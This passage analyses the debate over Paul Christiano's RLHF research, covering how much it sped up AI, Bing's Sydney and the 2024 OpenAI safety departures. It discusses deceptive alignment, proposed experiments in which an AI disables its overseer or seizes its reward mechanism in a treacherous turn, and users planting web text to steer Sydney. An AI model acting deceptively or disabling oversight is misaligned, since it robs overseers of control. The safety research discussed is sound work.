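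Christiano rejected the premise because he found several gaps in the reasoning behind it. Almost all the arguments apply to AI more capable than humans, and nobody knows how much more capable it has to be before they apply. If the approach still works somewhat above human level, it could help with the remaining research. The arguments also rely on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal it has. Christiano thought it was a completely open question whether this would happen despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments made it plausible but "definitely can't get you to 90% rather than 50%". He also did not think anyone had shown that RLHF could not be fundamentally improved.

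A research project can be worth doing even if it isn't likely to succeed, though an even chance of deceptive alignment would still be alarming. For someone who gives the whole approach a 50 per cent chance of working and thinks the research did little harm, half of the hoped-for benefit may easily be enough to justify it. Someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance can count only a twentieth of the benefit, and even a small amount of harm might outweigh that. The two could agree on everything that happened at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and still disagree about the value of the research because their forecasts differ.

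Christiano also expected to learn more before it was too late. In a written debate with a more pessimistic researcher in December 2022, he said that people could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance on weaker systems. He put the chance of studying deceptive alignment in advance at more than 50 per cent, if it was going to be a problem at all. He described an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats, but a clever enough AI could disable the overseer. Weaker models would try to cheat and get caught. If a stronger model behaved perfectly and then disabled the overseer without any earlier failed attempts, researchers would have seen a treacherous turn in the laboratory. He expected such a result to persuade the leading AI companies to slow down.

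He listed ways this plan could fail. Deception might appear in real systems without first appearing in the laboratory. Training with human judges might also suppress dangerous behaviour only in systems up to human level, so the first failures would come from more capable ones. This second possibility is quite close to the complaint that RLHF hides problems. He also broadly agreed with his opponent that neither RLHF nor interpretability would do much about another danger, in which AI systems that behave well individually become parts of a larger system that nobody has aligned.

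Casper and colleagues offer a useful outside check, at least on the methods of 2023. They separated problems that better practice could solve from "fundamental" ones, which no form of RLHF can fully overcome. Several of the fundamental problems concern the people who rate the model's outputs. They can't evaluate difficult work well, they can be misled, and they disagree with one another. In three studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, raters agreed with other raters or with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent of the time. When raters disagree, a single reward model tends to reflect the majority view.

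A reward model can learn to favour the worse action even when raters compare actions honestly. In one of the survey's examples, a rater always values an action of type A at 1. An action of type B is worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise values it at 0. The rater therefore prefers A in 60 per cent of comparisons, although the average value given to B is 4. The reward model learns to favour A because the comparisons record only which action the rater preferred, not by how much.

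Debate and similar methods are meant to help weak judges, so they might reduce some of these problems. They would help less with another problem in the survey, that a model can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received was correct. Christiano hoped adversarial training would help with this. In adversarial training, researchers search for situations that make a model misbehave and then train it on them. The survey gives some reason for caution, because even game-playing systems that beat the best humans have lost badly to opponents designed to exploit them.

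The survey thus agrees with Christiano that simple RLHF is not enough, but leaves open whether his improvements would make it enough. It recommends using several safety measures that fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. But it warns that such measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect the alternatives.

### When RLHF research counts as alignment research

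Christiano wrote that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research and not necessarily good for the world. He thought each project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure.

He wanted some projects to make models reliable in situations that never came up in training, or where even very rare failures would be disastrous. Others would get correct answers from a model when human judges can't easily tell whether it is right. He also wanted researchers to look for cases in which a model seems to have information that it doesn't report, and to create small, harmless versions of the failures that might eventually kill everyone.

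OpenAI's book-summary project fits this standard well, because the judges needed help from AI to do their job. InstructGPT is harder to place. Its contractors mostly judged answers that they could evaluate unaided, and customers liked the results. Christiano did allow that fixing ordinary faults, such as obvious untruths, can be useful if they are clearly alignment problems. So one could defend parts of InstructGPT, but only by pointing to particular failures it helped with, since people's preference for its answers wouldn't be enough.

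In 2022, other safety researchers had similarly thought that human feedback had been worth developing, but saw little reason for people concerned about safety to keep refining the basic method, for instance by getting the same result from fewer comparisons. Christiano was a little more favourable to further work, and was still excited about better feedback from humans and AI systems working together. He admitted that this would make AI more useful and so invite the same objections, but he "tentatively" thought it was worth doing.

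Christiano described RLHF to TIME as "a very early and natural step" towards a solution. When he later became head of AI safety at the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described it less carefully in his official biography, calling it a foundational AI safety technique.

### Regret and dual use

Christiano expressed no regret in the post, and in the footnote he added later he still called RLHF "great". When TIME asked him in 2023 why he had left OpenAI, he expressed no doubts about the research either. He said his real strength was theory. He also said that when several of his collaborators left to found Anthropic, he had more reason to work with people outside OpenAI and less reason to talk to people inside it. He had thought a little about influencing policy too, because he believed laboratories need outside pressure from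 people who are not seen as "lab partisans".

In October 2023, Christiano was still being asked whether he regretted his RLHF research. Patel's *Paul Christiano*, a three-hour podcast interview, lists that question first among its topics, together with whether alignment research is necessarily dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve both good and harmful ends. The two questions are connected because, if all useful alignment research also makes AI more powerful or more profitable, a researcher can't avoid the harm by choosing a better project and can only decide whether the benefit is large enough to justify it.

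A comment on the January post illustrates the difficulty well. Christiano wanted researchers to produce treacherous turns in the laboratory, and the commenter described how this might go. An AI learns to seize the mechanism that gives it rewards. The researchers start punishing it whenever it gets close, and it stops. To imitate a future AI that might first learn a great deal about its surroundings without doing anything suspicious, the researchers also reward this one for exploring. It now keeps away from the mechanism for a long time while it gets better at everything else, and then seizes it in a single attempt. The researchers have demonstrated a treacherous turn, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes an AI more capable.

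The commenter admitted that rewards for exploration were not a new idea, but worried that, in general, the more closely an experiment resembles the real danger, the more likely it is to produce the abilities that make the danger real. Christiano replied that the aim is to give weak systems the same motive for a treacherous turn that stronger systems might have, which doesn't require finding new abilities. He thought researchers could learn a lot from watching weak systems overpower weak overseers. His answer is convincing as long as weak systems can show this behaviour. If only quite capable systems do, the commenter's worry still applies.

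Early in the conversation with Patel, Christiano said he hoped people would build AI that they would be happy to let run a company for them, without first having to decide whether to hand the future over to machines. He said that if people could cope with AI only by being ready to hand over the world, they shouldn't have been building it. An AI that people can safely put in charge of a company would be a great success for alignment research, and many companies would pay for it.

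## How much did RLHF research speed up AI?

Christiano and his critics agreed that an AI that does what people want is easier to sell, but they disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to sales by early 2023. In his January post, Christiano wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He also argued that the progress safety researchers cause by accident should generally be a small part of the total, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each additional person in a busy field adds less than the one before. He allowed that the details of a particular case could outweigh this general argument.

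Oliver Habryka, who had called WebGPT one of OpenAI's most harmful projects a few months earlier, said in the comments that ChatGPT was such a case. He and Christiano then gave numerical estimates of the speedup, which is rare in arguments about acceleration, though both admitted they were guessing.

### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research would have. It had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he considered nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He later settled on an estimate that RLHF accounted for at least half.

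Christiano thought this was a large overestimate. He said ChatGPT came as a shock because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that something else, probably GPT-4, would soon have shown them. He accepted that people could reasonably consider the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", which is a criticism of his former employer rather than of RLHF. But he didn't think the release had led to $10 billion of spending that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

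He also suspected Habryka of counting the same credit many times. Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI, the transformer (the type of neural network behind GPT) and GPT-3 itself all affected how much money went into AI. If each gets credit for an enormous sum, the total is far more than the variation in investment it is supposed to explain.

Habryka replied by estimating total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought this figure varied by about 50 per cent depending on the year, and that half of the variation came from which products took off. That half is $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of it. He considered this share reasonable for what was by far the most successful AI product to date, and said that even 40 per cent wouldn't seem totally crazy.

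Christiano then found a mistake in his own objection. When many independent causes act at once, some push investment up while others push it down, so their effects partly cancel. Their variances add up, where variance is the square of the typical swing. If total investment typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². If Habryka's $50–125 billion is the typical swing due to products, a $10 billion effect accounts for at most 4 per cent of the variance. ChatGPT could therefore have had an effect of that size and still left enough variance for the other causes.

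Habryka's total is less reliable. Another commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, each would need about 55,000 people for it, out of a total workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. This assumed an average salary of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total, compared with Habryka's $100–400 billion. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allotted to start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent. A smaller total makes the same $10 billion more important, but also makes it harder to believe that one product attracted so much money.

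Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, they largely agreed on the dollar figures. An extra $10 billion on $200–500 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. He added that ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. They could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

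### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A simple calculation supports his guess. If progress were strictly proportional to spending, a one-year increase of that size would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of normal progress, and rushed spending is usually less productive. Overall, he thought that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

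Habryka estimated that RLHF research sped up AI by 8 to 16 weeks. He noted that this wasn't enormously far from Christiano's estimate, though the midpoint of his range is almost five times the midpoint of Christiano's. The difference comes from two assumptions.

Habryka believed that much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly into attempts to build AGI, while most AI investment pays for applications. His rough guess was that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a tenth of all AI investment goes into AGI research, the average dollar speeds up AGI 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, times as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If half of the money ChatGPT attracted goes into AGI research, the figure for the average ChatGPT dollar is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, which is 2.9 times as high. Habryka used a multiplier of 3 to 5 and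 stressed how uncertain he was about it.

Christiano had calculated one or two weeks for the money alone, which this multiplier raises to between 3 and 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks has to come mostly from his other assumption, that ChatGPT may have changed the race between companies. He saw a small chance that it had made a huge difference to the race, which can raise the average a good deal. He also expected the first round of extra investment to attract more.

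The race worried him for reasons other than how many weeks it might speed up AI. He expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI, and he considered both companies much less careful than the laboratories that were then ahead. A commenter disagreed about regulation, arguing that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and that a sudden run of unsettling AI products might make the public want rules too. Christiano wondered whether the number of people entering the field mattered more than the timing.

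The multiplier and the race are both hard to check, because a company's accounts don't separate spending on AGI from spending on better search results, and nobody can observe what Google would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT. But neither man's estimate supports the more extreme opinions that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by years or that its effect was too small to count.

Habryka thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit for the speedup. Half would be 4 to 8 weeks by his estimate and half a week to two weeks by Christiano's, but Christiano would not have accepted half. If the right share is a tenth, Christiano's estimate falls to less than three days.

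### Why people liked ChatGPT

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning on good conversations. He believed it mattered much more than RLHF that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to talk with ordinary users, whereas it had sold software developers access to earlier models. He also gave more weight to how easily anyone could try ChatGPT, and to the several years of progress the public had missed, including the considerable improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT.

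One commenter agreed that the excitement came mostly from a free and convenient chat window. The commenter thought journalists and investors would have been about as impressed if OpenAI had put an improvised mixture of imitation and clever prompts behind the same window. Another had tried conversing with an earlier model several times, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. A third had used GPT-3 for a month beforehand and found the two about equally convenient, but noticed that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. That commenter didn't think RLHF was the cause, because an experiment suggested that ChatGPT could take in more text at once, which has nothing to do with human feedback.

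Habryka's better argument was that RLHF gives developers more control over a chatbot. Earlier chatbots had got their makers into trouble by saying offensive things, and it is difficult to write enough example conversations to cover every way a user might provoke one. With RLHF, raters only have to mark down the bad answers that come up. Christiano replied that example conversations give developers finer control, though the results are worse, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were so much weaker. He was willing to bet that OpenAI had also used written examples for ChatGPT, and he was right. OpenAI's launch announcement describes trainers who, before the RLHF stage, wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The announcement doesn't reveal how good the model was before RLHF.

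Another commenter suggested a compromise that fits both men's points fairly well. RLHF might improve a model's good answers only modestly but have a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones. Companies care a lot about terrible answers when they decide whether to release a product. Average scores could therefore be similar with and without RLHF, even though a company would be willing to release only the model trained with it.

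### The davinci models

The closest thing to an experiment was a pair of GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI offered to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons on similar tasks, and they suggested that 003 was a real but modest improvement.

This supports him, but less than it seems to, because 002 was also trained using human feedback. According to OpenAI's index of its models, 002's training included outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Some people use "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning with a reward model, while others include any training that rewards a model according to people's ratings. In the broad sense, both models were trained with RLHF. Comparing them shows roughly what the reinforcement learning added, but not what OpenAI would have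 sold if nobody had thought of using human ratings.

The two models may also have differed in other ways. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. It could also have improved 003 with another technique. The InstructGPT experiments were a cleaner test because they compared training methods on the same base models, and there imitation alone produced only part of the improvement. But they too measured which answers people preferred, not how many customers a company would win or how badly a hostile user could make the model behave.

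One commenter mentioned CharacterAI, a service for chatting with invented characters. People seemed impressed with it, and it appeared to rely mostly on prompts and fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. It could be a good example of a popular chatbot without RLHF, but nobody in the discussion knew whether the company had used RLHF on the underlying model.

### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Within days users were sharing conversations full of insults and threats. Habryka saw this as new evidence of what a company gets when it uses the next best method after RLHF. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

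His argument depended on Microsoft having trained Sydney without RLHF, which he took from guesses by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern agreed that ordinary test scores reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when people try to make it misbehave. But he pointed out that Sydney had a search function. Some users tried to influence the chatbot's answers by planting text on the web for Bing to find, and the comparisons of the davinci models had not included that kind of attack.

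Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 LaMDA did not, and the commenter said both had been trained without RLHF. Better training examples might therefore have been enough to fix Sydney. Habryka found this plausible but was somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

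A month later, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. The model behind Sydney was therefore more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT. This counts against Christiano's view that chatbots had failed mainly because their models were too weak, since a stronger model made a much worse assistant. But it doesn't establish Habryka's explanation, because Microsoft identified only the underlying model and didn't say how the company had fine-tuned it.

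Microsoft's first remedy was also crude. It limited conversations to five exchanges, because the worst behaviour tended to appear in long ones. Christiano expected companies to use simple tricks like this if they didn't have RLHF. The limit partly worked, but it made the chatbot less useful.

Sydney also shows that attention doesn't always bring revenue. Its strange conversations made news around the world, so a badly behaved chatbot could certainly have alerted the public to what language models could do, but it might not have kept 100 million people coming back. If ChatGPT sped up AI mainly by startling rival companies, RLHF may have been almost unnecessary. Habryka's case is considerably stronger if the steady income afterwards mattered more.

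### Whether others would have built it

Christiano's team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he thought other people would have worked on it once it did. He gave ChatGPT as an example. As he understood it, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman had turned to language models because GPT-3 was so successful. Christiano expected that Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good even without the team's earlier work.

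Habryka wasn't impressed by this example, because Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka believed he would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at another company that Christiano and his circle had not influenced. He knew of no lab focused on capabilities that had set one up between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

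Other companies' lack of interest in RLHF is weak evidence that nobody else could have done it. The method had been public since the 2017 paper, which DeepMind researchers helped write. Companies may have ignored RLHF because they had no chatbot to sell yet, in which case they would have adopted it quickly once they had one. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to argue that if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, people who wanted sales would already have been working on it. But ChatGPT's success suggests that companies can overlook a profitable method for a couple of years.

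Christiano thought the sensible question was how much spending ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement when it came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and that excitement was worth $10 billion a year, then ChatGPT added about $2.9 billion in the meantime and nothing afterwards. That is 0.6 to 1.5 per cent of Habryka's total for 2023, or what the industry would spend in two to five days. The figure would be larger if the race between Google and Microsoft had a lasting effect of its own, as Habryka feared, or if GPT-4 without RLHF would have been another Sydney.

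Another commenter tried to turn the argument about replacement against Christiano, saying that his work had achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner or differently, and he thought this mattered a lot. He also said that a project that does some harm may still do more good, so one has to compare the two.

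Christiano was right to reject the dilemma, but the same estimate of how much later RLHF would have arrived without the work has to be used to judge both its harm and its benefit. Habryka had noticed people forgetting this. Over the previous two years, defenders of RLHF had told him that the work might well not happen without them, so he didn't think they could now excuse its commercial effects by saying that it would have happened anyway. Christiano was more consistent, since he had never claimed that RLHF depended on him.

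### Christiano's estimate of his own share

Long after publishing his post, Christiano added a footnote guessing that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years.

The arithmetic is correct. Those four years had 1,461 days, so 0.3 per cent is 4.4 days, 0.2 per cent is 2.9 days and 0.5 per cent is 7.3 days. The estimate is also consistent with his ranking. If each of the top 100 people had sped up AI by 0.3 per cent, together they would account for about 30 per cent of the progress, leaving about 70 per cent for everyone else and for better chips.

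This calculation covers only progress up to 2020, and ChatGPT came out two years later, so any effect through ChatGPT must be added. For illustration, if Christiano deserves a quarter of the credit for RLHF, and RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, his share is an eighth of ChatGPT's effect. That adds one to three and a half days if ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and one to two weeks if Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is correct. These figures would be smaller if they accounted for the chance that others would have done the same work. "A few days" is therefore a fair summary of Christiano's own beliefs, while Habryka's imply something closer to two weeks.

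The few days and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks are not directly comparable, because the first figure is for a single researcher and the second is for a product that needed hundreds of people and several years of work on larger models. Christiano agreed that a few days was in some sense a big acceleration for one person to have caused and shouldn't be dismissed, but he didn't think it was a major downside.

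### Whether slower progress would have lasted

Christiano reasoned that losing a week of 2018 to faster AI progress did little harm, because few people were then working to reduce the risk from AI. This holds if safety research and regulation grow in response to AI progress, since those preparations then also happen a week earlier. If they grow at their own pace whatever AI companies do, the lost week is one just before AI becomes dangerous, when many more people are working on the problem. Christiano leaned towards the first view. He expected most of the effective safety work to come once researchers had nearly dangerous systems in which they could observe reward hacking and deception.

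Christiano also believed that much of any delay would be made up later. If companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested more abruptly once they realized their mistake. He thought slower growth in spending would similarly lead to faster growth later, much as with a hardware overhang. He thought it significantly better for the training of the first world-changing AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company can presumably raise its spending from $1 billion to $10 billion fairly quickly, but would find it much harder to go from $10 billion to $100 billion.

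In an October 2023 podcast interview with Patel, Christiano guessed that if the world slowed AI development by a year at that point, half or even two thirds of the delay would later be lost because researchers would pick up the easy improvements faster. The net delay would be four to six months. This discount doesn't apply to his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT, which was already an estimate of how much later AGI would arrive.

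A commenter on the January post had two replies to this kind of reasoning. First, people might use the delay to agree not to rush ahead afterwards, so the lost time would never have to be made up. Second, more advanced AI may help safety researchers, but it also helps reckless developers and is harder to trust. The commenter thought it very risky to plan on advancing as fast as possible in the hope that a more advanced civilisation would be better at alignment.

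Christiano's conclusion was closer to the commenter's than his argument might suggest. He told Patel that slower AI development was on balance quite good, and that a pause in 2023 would be worthwhile even allowing for faster progress afterwards. He made an exception for a pause in which companies kept building chips and data centres, since they could then advance quickly when it ended. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, judged only by how much it sped up AI, but he was unsure. He considered it much less bad than speeding up AI in general, because governments had started to prepare. If ChatGPT hadn't drawn public attention, he thought, GPT-4 or its successor probably would have, leaving less time before any real danger.

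Patel found the logic circular, because slower progress is meant to leave more time for alignment research, yet alignment research makes AI more useful and so speeds it up. Christiano replied that if time were valuable only for alignment research, such research could never do more harm than good by speeding up AI. He said it could do so only because time also allows for other useful things, such as new laws and growing public understanding. He accepted that losing some of that time was a real harm, but still thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it had sped up AI by as much as a year.

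He thought neglecting alignment to slow AI down was one of the most damaging ways to gain time, and he preferred limits on computing power or on the AI systems themselves. In the January post he had compared it to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The comparison is a little unfair to people like Habryka, who mostly wanted safety researchers to work on something else and didn't need to hope that AI would stay bad at following instructions.

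By November 2026 Christiano believed it was time to slow down. Patel reported that in their interview that month, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if companies did not slow down, and wanted them to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models from theft. The newsletter thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his most obvious forecasting error was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

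This makes the weeks in dispute more valuable, because eight weeks are about 1.5 per cent of the time left if dangerous AI is ten years away and about 5 per cent if it is three years away. Faster progress than expected doesn't show that his estimates for RLHF were too low, since it can have causes unrelated to human feedback.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the advantage over Google

People now commonly give RLHF more credit for ChatGPT than Christiano did. The most prominent is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose neural network research underlies modern AI and who worked at Google until 2023. He introduced Christiano to journalists in October 2026 and, as BetaKit paraphrased him, said that RLHF had enabled the public release of today's chatbots and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)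 also describes RLHF as a technique that enabled the rollout of modern chatbots. Introducing the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), podcast host Rob Wiblin called it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

Hinton's opinion deserves the most weight because he was at Google when ChatGPT came out. It fits Habryka's argument about control fairly well. Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, by early 2022, so if RLHF gave OpenAI the lead Hinton describes, the models' raw ability can't have been all that mattered. Hinton's opinion is harder to reconcile with Christiano's claim that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

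Even so, OpenAI's advantage over Google did not necessarily speed up AI. Some of OpenAI's gain may have been business that Google would otherwise have had, and that part brought AGI no closer. The lead sped up AI mainly because Google then hurried to catch up, which is the race Habryka worried about.

Google could also have used RLHF earlier, since DeepMind, which belongs to the same parent company, had both the method and Geoffrey Irving. But Google had no chatbot trained with RLHF that anyone could use when OpenAI released one in November 2022. The people who decided to release it deserve at least part of the credit or blame for that.

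## The departures of 2024 from February to September

By 2024 the argument had moved from RLHF to the people in charge of OpenAI. In November 2023 the board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it did not trust him to be candid. Nearly all employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Sutskever, a board member, had taken part in the dismissal but soon publicly regretted it. The legal publication Lawfare noted that at the time one could read the episode as ordinary corporate politics. Then safety staff began to leave, and several gave much the same reason as the board had given for dismissing Altman.

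### William Saunders

William Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, after three years on the alignment team and its successor, Superalignment. In his announcement on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as William_S, he listed his projects but didn't say why he had left or how much any of them had helped. He had helped develop critiques, a kind of scalable oversight in which language models point out mistakes in other models' output. He then developed a way for a language model to explain features, the patterns that a model responds to internally. Finally, he managed a team of four whose research led to a free tool for examining features.

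Saunders explained himself in August, in an essay called *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wrote that at OpenAI he sometimes imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. In the nightmare version, he joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, then watches what happens to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, knowing he bears a small share of the responsibility.

The essay also describes a safety promise that Saunders helped to secure. OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating how dangerous a model is. A model at the highest level, "Critical", might for example help someone create a new disease that could kill millions. The draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release such a model, and a senior executive asked whether there might be cases where the company would want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models rated High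 or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. OpenAI made the promise, and he gave the company some credit for it.

This is probably the most specific claim to have made OpenAI safer among the statements of 2024, and it isn't about Saunders's research. How much credit he deserves depends on whether the others would have won the argument without him. He wasn't satisfied with the result, because the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the staff committee that advised him. He also saw almost no attempt to find an alternative to racing other companies. After the board crisis, he didn't trust the old board to govern well or the leadership to act in good faith. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* quotes a shorter explanation Saunders gave on a podcast, that he didn't want to end up working for "the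 Titanic of AI".

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Superalignment, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, thezvi wrote that the breach seemed technical and harmless, but that OpenAI might have had no choice, given that people are reluctant to discuss exactly what was leaked.

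Aschenbrenner gave his account of his dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June. He said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He believed the real reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to members of the board, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising such concerns. Outsiders can't check who is right about the dismissal, though Saunders later supported the claim about weak security. Aschenbrenner did not judge his own research in this account.

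Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, quit the same month because he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Unlike most of the others, he also judged his own time there. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he did not regret joining, and that he had learned useful things and felt he had "probably made a positive difference". But he wished he had left before the board crisis, when he was already considering leaving.

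Kokotajlo didn't specify the difference, but he described a plan from 2022. AI companies would test for long-term risks and promise in advance how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers could then base laws on those promises. OpenAI had made such promises, but in August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan, and he and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith.

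If Kokotajlo's work served that plan, it lost much of its value when OpenAI opposed the legislation, even if the work was good. He also said that publishing research on the risks of AGI had become harder because OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Research that stays inside a company can still make its models safer, but people outside it can't use the research.

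### The resignations of May

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he praised its leaders by name. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally, which turned out to be a new AI company. He didn't mention Superalignment. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, as of January 2025, he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. His praise is hard to take at face value because he had helped to remove Altman six months earlier, but it would be equally wrong to assume that he privately shared the complaints of Leike, his co-lead, who left within hours of him.

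Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who reported to Brundage, also gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. When she announced it on X about a week later, she said she had decided independently but shared their concerns. Her own, broader list of concerns included how OpenAI made decisions, whether it enforced its policies, how open and accountable it was, and what its technology might do to inequality, rights and the environment. She spoke warmly of her teammates and criticized only the company, not their research.

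Leike's first announcement consisted of the words "I resigned." He explained them in a thread on X on 17 May.

### Jan Leike's thread

Leike started with his team's work. He said it had launched InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model with RLHF, published the first work on scalable oversight of language models, and pioneered automated interpretability, in which one AI model explains the inner parts of another. He listed weak-to-strong generalisation last. In this work, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and see whether it can outperform the weaker one, much as a very capable AI would have to outperform its human supervisors. The claim about InstructGPT is right only for models offered to customers, since Ziegler and colleagues had trained GPT-2 with human feedback in 2019.

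Leike was plainly proud of this record, in which he listed InstructGPT first. He didn't discuss how many weeks RLHF might have brought advanced AI forward, though Christiano and Habryka had argued about this sixteen months earlier.

He criticized OpenAI, which he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, robustness against attacks, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. He worried that the company wasn't on course to get these right. In recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Over the past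 years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to change the culture.

Most of the items on his list lay outside his own team's work, so he was doing more than asking for a bigger budget. The thread would be stronger evidence if it named a product that OpenAI had released too early or a decision that he had opposed. It also leaves out the awkward fact that ChatGPT, OpenAI's most prominent product, relied on the method he had just put at the top of his team's achievements. He has since become more optimistic about alignment.

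Altman answered the same day that he was very sad to see Leike go, and that "he's right we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then wrote a longer reply. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and had called for international governance before this was popular. They also said it had put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely, and had since kept improving the model's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse. They expected the future to be harder than the past, so safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they cited the Preparedness Framework as a way to ensure this. They didn't yet know when future systems would be safe enough to release, and said it was fine if safety delayed the releases.

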